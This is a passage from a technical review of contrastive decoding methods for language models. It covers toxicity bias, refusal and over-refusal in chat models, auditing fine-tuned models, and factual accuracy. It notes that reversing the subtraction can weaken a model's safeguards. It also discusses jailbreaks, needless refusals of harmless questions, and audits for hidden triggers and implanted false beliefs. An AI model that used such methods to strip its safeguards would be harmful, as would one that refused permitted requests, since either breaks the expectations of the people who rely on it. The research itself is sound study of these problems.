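Perspective API and the toxic models in DExperts both learned from online comments that people labelled for toxicity, and these labels are biased. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes that toxicity detectors associate features of African-American English with toxicity. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for such errors. Annotators who don't know the dialect often misjudge it, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear in them unusually often.

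A model fine-tuned on these comments will presumably assign such words a higher probability in harmless sentences too, so subtracting it lowers their scores there. The expert in DExperts cancels the style of online comments, but it can't cancel this difference, because these words are rarer in the comments it was trained on. Automatic scoring won't reveal the problem, since a scorer with the same bias counts the missing words as an improvement.

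Xu and colleagues tested four other detoxification methods on GPT-2 Medium, using the same comment dataset as DExperts, and measured perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activations during generation, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was about three times its perplexity on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. With GeDi, the closest of the four methods to DExperts, that ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting. Human raters also found that text generated with each of the four methods strayed from the topic more often after prompts in African-American English.

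*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern after removing toxic documents from a model's training data. The model got worse at predicting all kinds of text, but it worsened more on text about women than about men, and more on African-American than on White-Aligned English. The researchers also had people check continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, and after strong detoxification most of these were false alarms. In the most strictly filtered model, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Once real toxicity is low, lowering the score further may mostly remove harmless mentions of minorities.

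Human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues weaken the objection. Perspective API flagged a toxic continuation from the filtered model for 22% of prompts in African-American English, against 14% in White-Aligned English. Human raters found very little toxicity after either (averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04). So the filtering reduced real toxicity for both dialects, even though it made the model worse at predicting both, African-American English in particular. Welbl and colleagues also think less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off.

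Neither study tested DExperts, but *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) did. DExperts reduced toxicity more than any other method in the comparison, but it increased social bias above GPT-2's level. This study also measured bias with an automatic classifier, so the result needs some caution, but it is the most direct evidence that the problem extends to subtraction.

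Self-debiasing uses no labelled comments, but it still depends on what the model associates with toxicity. Schick and colleagues tested a variant on pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. It reduced the overall preference for the stereotyped sentence in all three models tested, but for sexual orientation the preference grew in all three, in the worst case from 68% to 77% of pairs. Schick and colleagues suspect this happened because both sentences in a pair can be hostile, which leaves the method little to distinguish. Some categories contain only a few dozen pairs.

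Perspective API will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers won't be able to repeat the 2021 tests with the same scorer after that.

### Detoxifying the training data instead

More recent work uses subtraction to generate training text, so the trained model can run without a reference model slowing it down. *UniDetox* generates this text from GPT-2 XL by contrastive decoding, and training on it also made OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B less toxic. But training on ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL made other models somewhat less toxic too, so part of the benefit doesn't come from subtraction.

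Shao and colleagues prompt a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to rewrite hateful sentences acceptably. The reference is a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they fine-tuned on the hateful text. As in self-debiasing, the program penalizes only tokens that the toxic model favours. It penalizes more of them, and more heavily, when the two models' predictions differ more. It then generates 18 candidate rewrites and picks the one that best combines a low Detoxify score with similarity to the original.

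The size of the penalty is questionable because it is proportional to the absolute value of the toxic model's logit, and the zero point of that model's logits is arbitrary.

After fine-tuning on 640 rewritten texts, GPT-2 XL produced a toxic continuation for 18% of ToxiGen prompts, down from 54%. (The abstract's drop "from 0.42 to 0.18" is measured from the best earlier methods.) In a simpler setup with one rewrite per text, the instruction alone lowered the rate to 48% and adding the one-sided subtraction lowered it to 26%, so the subtraction accounted for most of the reduction for GPT-2 XL.

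The results differ for three larger models. The table shows the share of prompts with a toxic continuation after fine-tuning on rewrites produced by different methods. Plain subtraction uses α = 0.5 and a plausibility threshold of 0.1. The last column covers five variants of the one-sided method.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Instruction alone | With plain subtraction | With one-sided subtraction |
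|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 25% | 15% | 16–20% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 19% | 19% | 16–19% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 18% | 20% | 13–19% |

Most of the improvement here comes from fine-tuning on rewrites made without subtraction. The one-sided rule also has no consistent advantage over plain subtraction. The one-sided rule helped more on prompts about people with disabilities, whom the fine-tuning texts did not cover. With the instruction alone, 25–30% of these prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 12–23% under the one-sided rule. Subtraction had almost no effect when a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, and it made the text worse when a 0.5-billion-parameter model did.

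After fine-tuning on the rewrites, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output rose from 7 to 18, its diversity fell from 0.44 to 0.21, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 40.9% to 38.6%. The instruction alone caused almost the same loss of fluency and diversity, so subtraction isn't the main cause. Newer models showed a similar pattern. For LLaMA3.1-8B, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 55% to 20%, diversity from 0.45 to 0.25, and MMLU accuracy from 47% to 44%.

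Detoxify both helped select the rewrites and scored the fine-tuned models, which gives the method an advantage over DExperts in Shao and colleagues' comparison. Like Perspective API, Detoxify was trained on labelled online comments, so it may have the same biases. The paper reports no human ratings of toxicity. Hateful text can also get a low score. One published rewrite replaces a slur for Jews with a neutral word but keeps the claim that they are in control.

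## Can subtraction make chat models safer without making them refuse too much?

Subtraction can make chat models refuse more harmful requests or fewer harmless ones, but it is harder to show that it does both. The main text-only studies, all from 2024, measured one kind of error in detail and barely examined the other. A later test found that a heavy contrast weight can ruin answers that were already safe.

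Unlike the models in the toxicity tests, a chat model can decline to answer. It can therefore also fail by refusing a harmless question, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

### Subtracting the response to a bad instruction

In ROSE, Zhong and colleagues use the system prompt to request safe and honest answers in the base run. In the reference run, they use it to request an unhelpful, dishonest assistant that ignores moral and legal limits. For written answers, they use the equivalent of α = 1.

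The table shows results for Alpaca-13B, an early instruction-following model. Each score is the percentage of responses that ChatGPT judged harmless or, for XSTest, counted as refusals.

| Test | Safety prompt | Reverse prompt | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 71.5 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 60.3 | 26.4 | 74.3 |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 74.5 | 47.0 | 85.5 |

ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's scores by 7.5 to 11.5 points on the same tests. The safety prompt alone had a much larger effect on this model, raising its DangerousQA score from 25 to 69, and ROSE then added 7.5 points. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, ROSE improved scores by only about one point on average across ten models.

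Zhong and colleagues also tried a nonsense reference prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler. On CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour, it raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 71.7%, while the reverse prompt raised it to 72.5%. Most of the reverse prompt's gain evidently didn't depend on asking for bad behaviour. On SafetyBench, however, the nonsense prompt didn't help.

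ROSE showed no loss of general ability. Alpaca-7B's accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 48%, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of following everyday instructions, rose from 37 to 43. But few everyday instructions look dangerous, so these tests would probably miss an increase in needless refusals. XSTest is designed to detect such refusals and includes 250 harmless questions alongside 200 harmful ones, but Zhong and colleagues report results only for the harmful ones.

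### Training the two prompts

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the handwritten prompts with soft prompts in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the user's question. Training can adjust these vectors gradually, which it can't do with words.

They had ChatGPT write 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions, and collected three responses to each from a version of Llama 2 without safety training. They trained one prompt to make refusals of the harmful instructions more likely and compliant answers less likely, and the other to do the reverse. To prevent needless refusals, they also trained both prompts to keep the responses to harmless instructions likely. Training took under three minutes per model and left the model's own weights unchanged.

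At α = 1, the method subtracts the run with the harmful prompt from the run with the safe one. The following figures are averages over seven models and five sets of 100 harmful questions, with ChatGPT as the judge.

| Decoding method | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| Handwritten safety prompt, no subtraction | 71% |
| Subtracting a run with a handwritten opposite prompt | 84% |
| Subtracting a run with no system prompt | 85% |
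| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | 92% |

Models with little safety training gained most. Vicuna-13B, which already gave harmless responses 92% of the time, reached about 97% with each of the three kinds of subtraction. The trained prompts also helped Mistral-7B-Instruct resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its share of harmless responses rose from 21% to 75% under a role-play jailbreak.

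Part of the improvement comes from the trained safety prompt, which beat the handwritten one even without subtraction. The effect of subtraction also depends heavily on which responses are already likely in the base run. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmful prompt's run from a run with no system prompt, the Llama 2 model gave harmless responses to only 15–19% of questions on three tests. With the trained safety prompt in the base run, it reached 93–96%. Presumably the model without a safety prompt gave refusals so little probability that subtraction couldn't make them more likely than harmful responses.

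Zhao and colleagues tested helpfulness on only 100 AlpacaEval instructions and 100 TruthfulQA questions for each of three models. Two models performed about as well as before. The third, Guanaco-7B, saw its win rate against an older OpenAI model fall from 92% to 85%, a difference that could be chance in a sample this small. They didn't count refusals of harmless questions.

### Reversing the sign

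Self-Contrastive Decoding works in the opposite direction. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a word like "kill" influenced models about as much in harmless questions as in harmful ones. Adding a safety prompt increased this influence and made stock refusals much more likely, reducing their perplexity for Llama-2-7B from 83 to 22.

Their method takes the difference that the safety prompt makes to the logits and removes more than all of it. The paper's recommended setting of 2.5 gives

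2.5 × logit without the prompt − 1.5 × logit with the prompt

which is the common formula at α = 1.5, with the safety-prompted run as the reference. (A setting of 1 in the paper's notation just deletes the safety prompt.)

The table gives average refusal rates on harmless questions for eight models. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write OKTest, a set of 300 such questions that contain alarming words.

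| Method | XSTest, harmless questions | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 37% | 28% |
| No system prompt | 21% | 14% |
| Prompt that puts helpfulness first | 20% | 13% |
| Self-Contrastive Decoding | 5% | 7% |

Deleting the safety prompt therefore achieves half of the reduction on XSTest and more than half on OKTest, without a second run of the model. The 5% may also be slightly optimistic, because Shi and colleagues compared values of the weight α on the same XSTest questions. For Llama-2-7B, refusals fell from 38% at α = 0 to 10% at α = 1.5, then rose to 17% at α = 2.

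The evidence on safety is weaker. In paired comparisons on two sets of harmful prompts, the new responses were nearly as safe as the original ones, but Shi and colleagues don't report how often the models complied with harmful requests.

Self-Contrastive Decoding does nearly the opposite of the method in the third row of the previous section's table, where Zhao and colleagues subtract a run with no system prompt. Both methods use the difference between a run with a safety prompt and a run without one, and their prompts are nearly the same. Zhao and colleagues add this difference, which produces more refusals, while Self-Contrastive Decoding subtracts it, which produces fewer. Reversing the sign also reversed the effect in ROSE's weight sweep, where negative weights, which add the reverse prompt's logits instead of subtracting them, lowered Alpaca-7B's score on CValues. People can therefore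 also use the operation to weaken a model's safeguards.

A made-up example shows why either direction can look like an improvement. Suppose the safety prompt raises a refusal's logit by 2 relative to a compliant answer's, whatever the question. The numbers below are the refusal's margin, meaning its logit minus the compliant answer's. With greedy decoding, the model refuses when the margin is positive.

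| Logits used | Cautious model, harmful question | Cautious model, harmless question | Lenient model, harmful question | Lenient model, harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × no prompt − 1.5 × safety prompt | +3 | −2 | −6 | −11 |
| No prompt | +6 | +1 | −3 | −8 |
| Safety prompt | +8 | +3 | −1 | −6 |
| 2 × safety prompt − no prompt | +10 | +5 | +1 | −4 |

The cautious model makes both decisions correctly only in the top row, and the lenient model only in the bottom row. Subtraction has just moved the point at which each model starts to refuse. The margins for harmful and harmless questions differ by 5 throughout, so neither model has become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

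Real safety prompts won't shift every question equally. But if the shift depends mostly on alarming words, as the influence of "kill" suggests, it will be similar for harmful and harmless questions that share those words. A single set of weights could then still reduce one error without increasing the other, as long as the model has enough margin. Testing this requires measuring both errors on the same model at several weights, which none of these three studies reports.

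### Subtracting only after an alarm

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested how much damage constant subtraction does to a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reference was a version of the same model with its refusals trained away and an unsafe system prompt. On BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions, subtracting at every token reduced harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6% at the highest weight. The quality score for answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. (The score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer to one of its own.)

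This setting is extreme because a weight of 1.0 in the paper's notation corresponds to an infinite α, and the formula has no plausibility threshold. The 2022 tests suggest that the output would collapse. Some of the apparent safety gain may come from text too broken to be harmful.

The remedy in *CARE* is to intervene only where needed. The program holds back the latest 40 tokens while a guard model, a separate classifier, checks them for harm. If the guard raises an alarm, the program deletes those tokens and generates them again with some intervention, up to five times. The user never sees the deleted text, but has to wait for the replacement. Hu and colleagues compared several interventions:

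| Intervention after an alarm | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just sample again | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Subtraction, weight 0.5 (α = 1) | 9.2% | 57.7 | 65.5 |
| Subtraction, weight 1.0 | 4.6% | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| Args Decoding | 6.6% | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| Introspection | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

Args Decoding uses the guard's score to choose among candidate tokens. In Introspection, the paper's own method, the model writes a short criticism of its answer, beginning with an apology, and then continues from there.

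The guard prevents a near-total collapse in answer quality under strong subtraction, but quality is still almost nine points lower than with sampling again. At α = 1, subtraction does little more than sampling again. Introspection matches the safety of the strongest subtraction, gives better answers and adds about the same delay, so subtraction isn't the best intervention in this comparison.

Hu and colleagues also tried subtracting for the rest of the answer after the first alarm, without further checks. At the highest weight, this cut harmful responses to 3.5% and the wait to 40 tokens, but lowered the quality score to 45.4.

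### When the danger is in the picture

The same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on the image that comes with it. "How do I run faster?" calls for a different answer if the image shows a cliff rather than a park. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B barely used the images. Replacing them with blank ones changed its average accuracy on such questions by only 0.02 percentage points.

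SafeCoDe subtracts the model's logits for a noisy copy of the image, as Leng and colleagues did. It also uses a separate judge model to classify the situation as safe or unsafe, based on the question, the image and a caption. Depending on the result, it raises or lowers the logits of words that begin refusals, usually for only about the first five tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on Qwen3-VL-32B. MSSBench pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe image, so a model that always complies scores about 50%. It covers both conversation and embodied tasks, in which the model chooses actions in an environment it can see. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

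| Method | MSSBench, conversation | MSSBench, embodied tasks | MOSSBench, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 54.0% | 52.8% | 23.7% |
| Judge's verdict only | 60.9% | 54.3% | 10.7% |
| Subtraction only | 66.3% | 47.4% | 6.7% |
| Both | 65.5% | 64.4% | 6.3% |

In conversation, subtraction alone reduced both kinds of error. The share of unsafe scenes the model responded to correctly rose from 13% to 37%, while accuracy on safe scenes stayed at 95% and needless refusals on MOSSBench fell sharply. This is better evidence than the prompt-based studies provide. The result makes sense because the reference model is given a noisy image, which lacks the information that distinguishes safe scenes from unsafe ones. The logit gap can therefore favour refusing in an unsafe scene and answering in a safe one.

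Even the full method missed 63% of the unsafe scenes in conversation, and subtraction alone made embodied tasks worse, mostly by lowering accuracy on safe ones. Results also depended on the judge. Overall accuracy on MSSBench was 65.0% with GPT-4o as judge and 63.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B judging for itself. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was only 55.9% and needless refusals rose to 14.8%, which was worse than using no judge. Response times increased by 15–24%.

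### Using subtraction to audit a model

Subtraction can also reveal what fine-tuning has taught a model. This involves using the original model as the reference and subtracting its logits from the fine-tuned model's. The difference shows what the training made more likely, and after training on human preferences, one can read it as an implicit reward.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) applies this idea to bad behaviour that is too rare for ordinary tests to catch. According to *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire samples answers to ordinary user messages and measures how much more often harmful answers appear after amplification. Goodfire's targets include hidden triggers and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more generally.

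Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of a harmful opening word from one in a million to one in 10,000. At α = 1, the formula multiplies the new probability by 100, to about one in 100, so a few hundred samples will probably contain the word. The amplified rate is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves in normal use. A plausibility threshold of 0.1 would prevent this amplification, because it removes a token this rare in almost every context.

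Brzozowski and colleagues looked for implanted false claims rather than behaviour. They took four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each in five versions fine-tuned on synthetic documents full of false claims about one subject. The auditing program left out the chat formatting and started each text with either nothing or a single word such as "The". It sampled 50 continuations per model at α = 1 and β = 0.1. Another language model summarised them, and a grader compared the summary with the implanted claims.

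The texts often reproduced the claims exactly. One model's text included a fictitious 12–0 committee vote in favour of the drug Relyvrio and a fictitious 37% reduction in functional decline. Sixteen of the 20 models averaged at least 4 out of 5, a score that requires two or more specific facts. The Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that needs access to a model's internal activations, averaged 2.4 and usually identified only the general subject. For the smaller models, it also took 48 minutes on average, compared with 17 seconds for the newer method.

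Not all of this success comes from subtraction, as the scores at different weights show. (α = 0 means ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model.)

| α | Gemma-3-1B, no threshold | Gemma-3-1B, β = 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no threshold | Qwen3-32B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
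| 10 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 |

With β = 0.1, subtraction at α = 1 raises Qwen3-32B's score by only 0.36 over ordinary sampling without a threshold. It almost doubles the score of ordinary sampling with the same threshold, but the threshold had lowered that score from 3.13 to 1.82. When neither method uses a threshold, subtraction raises the score by 0.83.

Large weights hurt recovery without a token filter. Brzozowski and colleagues attribute the decline in Gemma's scores to nonsense tokens dominating the output, and with β = 0.1 its scores held up even at α = 10. The larger model needed a looser filter. At β = 0.5, its score never exceeded 1.9 because the filter removed the implanted facts before subtraction could promote them. These scores measure recovered facts, not coherence, so they may miss some damage to the writing.

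The audits also turned up a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to teach the models about. She appeared in texts about all five subjects, from cake baking to Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and kept reusing the name. She appeared in 25–56% of the training documents for four of the subjects, but in only 0.5% of those on baking. Yet 49% of the audit texts on baking named her, a discrepancy that Brzozowski and colleagues could not resolve. An auditor therefore can't infer how common something was in the training data from how often it appears in the amplified text.

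The method also worked on models fine-tuned on existing reasoning datasets, including one trained on four datasets at once. It needs full logits from both the original and fine-tuned models, so it can't be used with services that return only the few most likely tokens.

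## Does subtraction make text models more accurate?

The answer depends on what "accurate" means, because recalling a fact, staying faithful to a supplied document and reasoning to an answer are different tasks. If a user asks who holds an office and the document names the previous holder, then, as Huang points out, copying that name is faithful to the document but factually wrong, and the document doesn't support the correct answer.

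In chat models, subtraction improves factual recall by a few percentage points at most when the model writes its own answers, and by much more on multiple-choice tests. When the model is given a document, subtraction helps mainly if the document contradicts what the model learned in training. The clearest gains in reasoning are on grade-school mathematics, with 2023 models that had no instruction tuning.

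### Subtracting an early layer

DoLa subtracts an early layer's prediction. Chuang and colleagues motivated this method by examining at which layer LLaMA-7B's predictions stop changing. In a sentence about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, the predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last layers. The predictions for words like "was", and for words copied from the question, had stopped changing by the middle layers. Subtracting an early layer should therefore mostly affect the factual words.

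DoLa uses the pure log-ratio with a plausibility threshold of 0.1. Its choice of layer is only partly automatic, because Chuang and colleagues first use validation data to pick a group of layers for each task. *PruneCD (2025)* replaces DoLa's early layer with a copy of the model that has some layers removed.

The main test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. The multiple-choice version measures the probability the model assigns to each given answer, without having it write anything. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best answer has the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability assigned to true answers. In the free-generation version, fine-tuned GPT-3 models classify each written answer by whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

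The table shows percentages for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa.

| LLaMA model | MC1 | MC2 | Written answers: true | Written answers: true and informative | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
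| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 barely changed for the three larger models. MC2 is hard to interpret because the program scores every token below the plausibility threshold as −1000. An answer with one fewer such token than the others then gets virtually all the probability, however small the real difference between them.

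The written answers are better evidence. LLaMA-33B gave fewer true answers with DoLa because it declined fewer questions. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it had no comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it wrote that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false. However, a larger share of its informative answers were true (53% with DoLa, against 46% without). This share rose for the other three models too, so DoLa did more than make the models answer more often.

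Subtracting LLaMA-7B from LLaMA-33B raised the share of true answers to 81.5%, but 63% of all answers were "I have no comment".

### Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate

In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) present Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, which fine-tunes the reference to make things up. They had ChatGPT turn true statements into false ones, for instance by moving a conference from Bangkok to Singapore. For TruthfulQA, they trained the reference on 10,000 questions paired with false answers, and for biographies, on 3,500 false ones. Ideally, the reference keeps the base model's language skills and differs only in preferring falsehoods.

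*Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the reference model's training harder. At each step, the method slightly shifts the numerical representation of the input in the direction that makes the false answer hardest to predict, then trains the reference on both the original and the shifted version. This is meant to teach the reference falsehoods more general than those in the training examples. *DHI* instead induces hallucinations from factual data by changing what the training rewards.

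The following results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Greedy decoding is the baseline.

| Method | TruthfulQA MC1 (multiple choice) | TruthfulQA MC2 (multiple choice) | FActScore (free generation) | TriviaQA (free generation) | Natural Questions (free generation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 37.6 | 54.6 | 63.8 | 46.5 | 23.5 |
| DoLa | 33.0 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 47.1 | 24.0 |
| Induce-then-Contrast Decoding | 46.3 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 50.9 | 26.2 |
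| Regularized Contrastive Decoding | 50.1 | 74.4 | – | 51.2 | 26.6 |

FActScore splits a generated biography into single statements and measures the share that a knowledge source supports. TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ) contain short-answer questions, and the scores here are the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted one.

Induce-then-Contrast Decoding raised MC1 by almost 9 points and MC2 by more than 14, but raised the three free-generation scores by only 2.5 to 4.4. The model wrote a biography for 36.1% of requests, compared with 37.5% before, so the FActScore gain didn't come from refusing many more of them. GPT-4 compared biographies of 80 people written with and without the method, and judged the ones written with it more factual for 32 people and less factual for 17.

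DoLa's large gains did not carry over to this chat model, where it lowered MC1 and FActScore and added only about half a point on the two short-answer tests. Subtracting a smaller chat model also lowered FActScore, from 64.4 to 60.3, with Llama-2-70B-Chat as the base and the 7-billion-parameter version as the reference. These tests come from papers that present rival methods, so their settings may not have been the best for DoLa.

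Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned references on four datasets and reported the best result for each benchmark, which can exaggerate gains. This hardly affects the comparison between Induce-then-Contrast Decoding and greedy decoding, because Induce-then-Contrast Decoding scored between 50.5 and 50.9 on TriviaQA whichever dataset they used. But they also chose among three sizes of shift for their own method, so its 0.3-point lead on TriviaQA could easily come from having more settings to choose from.

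Their explanation for that lead is also doubtful. They use a question about when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland, where the right answer is 1995 and a common wrong answer is 1986. They argue that Induce-then-Contrast Decoding fails because its reference model assigns a lower probability to the second "9" in 1995, so the subtraction penalizes that token too much. But under the formula, a lower reference probability raises a token's score. If the method fails, it must be for another reason, such as an even larger drop in the probability the reference assigns to the "8" in 1986.

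The two papers report different side effects on ARC, a set of science questions. Zhang and colleagues found that Induce-then-Contrast Decoding raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.3%, while Sheng and colleagues found a drop from 54.8% to 49.8% on the harder part of the test. Both found a loss of half a point or less on MMLU.

Training the model directly on true statements, an alternative to subtraction, made it less accurate in one test. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,500 factual biographies, its FActScore fell from 63.8 to 28.7. The fine-tuned model answered 99.5% of requests, presumably because it had been trained to write about people it had no information about.

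### Scattering the model's attention

*HICD* needs labelled examples but no second model. It pairs each question with right and wrong answers and uses gradients to measure how much each attention head affects the model's predictions. In the reference run, it makes the most important heads spread their attention equally over all preceding tokens, so they no longer pick out the relevant ones.

Subtraction produced some large gains on multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 77.6% to 84.2%. Using attention heads chosen on other tasks also raised accuracy, to between 80.4% and 83.4%. Results on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, were mixed. Llama-2-7B's MC2 score rose from 43.3 to 51.3, but its MC1 score fell from 28.5 to 24.0.

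The free-generation tests all supply a text to work from. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with greedy decoding as the baseline.

| Method | News summaries: overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-L) | News summaries: factual consistency (FactKB) | Questions about altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.7 | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| DoLa | 19.8 | 47.7 | 58.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 18.7 | 63.2 | 72.5 |
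| HICD | 19.8 | 62.4 | 72.6 |

DoLa again made almost no difference. HICD did about as well as context-aware decoding, a simpler method that needs no labelled examples.

### Subtracting the answer without the document

In context-aware decoding, Shi and colleagues subtract the model's predictions without the document from its predictions with the document. They set α, the weight of the subtraction, to 1 for documents that conflict with the model's knowledge and to 0.5 for summaries.

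One of their tests is NQ-Swap, the source of the altered documents in the table above. It takes a document that answers a question and replaces the answer with a random name of the same kind. A response counts as correct if it gives the replacement. In another test, MemoTrap, the model must finish a well-known phrase with an unusual word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% with greedy decoding to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, and from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap.

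FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, an instruction-tuned model that already followed the document, gained much less, improving from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap. On the original questions with unaltered documents, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5 having trained on that dataset. If so, the model had already learned many of the answers, and subtraction removed useful knowledge.

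The summary results need more caution. LLaMA-30B's FactKB score on CNN-DM, a set of news articles, rose from 76.8 to 87.8, but the baseline was nucleus sampling, a form of random sampling. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics (2026)* shows how much the choice of decoding method can matter. A LLaMA model's summaries of XSum news articles scored about 67 for factual consistency with random sampling, 84 with greedy decoding and 86 with beam search.

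Subtraction can produce some of the same benefit by making sampling less random. At α = 0.5 the formula multiplies the base logits by 1.5, which works like lowering the temperature wherever the reference gives the candidate tokens similar logits. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* attributes the gains reported on image models to this kind of shift towards greedy decoding. The shift can't explain all of the gains in the table above, because the FactKB score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by almost 17 points over greedy decoding, but its summaries also overlapped slightly less with the human-written ones.

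### When the document agrees with the model

Context-aware decoding typically fails when the document only confirms what the model already knew. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor, Richard Harris, died. The model correctly answers Michael Gambon, both without a document and with one that mentions Harris's death and names Gambon as his successor. With context-aware decoding, it answers Harris.

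Made-up probabilities show how this can happen. For simplicity, each name is a single token.

| Answer | With the document | Without the document | Result at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Gambon | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Richard Harris | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The document can't make Gambon much more likely, because his probability was already close to 1. But its mention of the first actor raises Harris's very low probability 12-fold. The subtraction raises Harris's score because of that increase, even though Gambon is much more likely in both runs. Harris scores higher than Gambon at any weight above about 0.77. A plausibility threshold of 0.1 wouldn't exclude Harris, since his probability of 0.12 is above the cut-off of 0.085.

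This is the same error as with "unicorn", but it matters more here because a system that retrieves documents for every question will often retrieve something the model already knows.

Tao and Agrawal tested for this on three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B, using greedy decoding. They made three sets of 300 questions. In the first, the model already knew the answer and the document restated it. In the second, the model knew the answer but the document contained a misleading detail, such as a nearby year. In the third, the model was wrong without the document and right with it.

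Some errors on the misleading documents occur even without subtraction. The model had learned that the United States normalized relations with China on January 1, 1979, but when given a document that mentions a 1978 announcement, it answered 1978 with ordinary decoding. Two GPT-5 models also lost accuracy on such documents without subtraction.

### Adaptive versions

Two methods are meant to avoid the problem by changing the weight at each token. AdaCAD, as Tao and Agrawal describe it, subtracts more when the two runs disagree more, and CoCoA also accounts for how confident each run is. Neither is reliable, because the weight rarely falls to zero. Both gave Richard Harris as the answer to the Dumbledore question.

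Huang describes Contrastive Decoding with Abstention as adding a third run with a prompt for declining to answer. The method mixes the three predictions according to confidence, so the model can decline when neither its memory nor the document seems reliable, but confidence doesn't guarantee that either source is right.

Tao and Agrawal's own method mostly chooses between the two runs instead of subtracting. At each token, it follows three rules:

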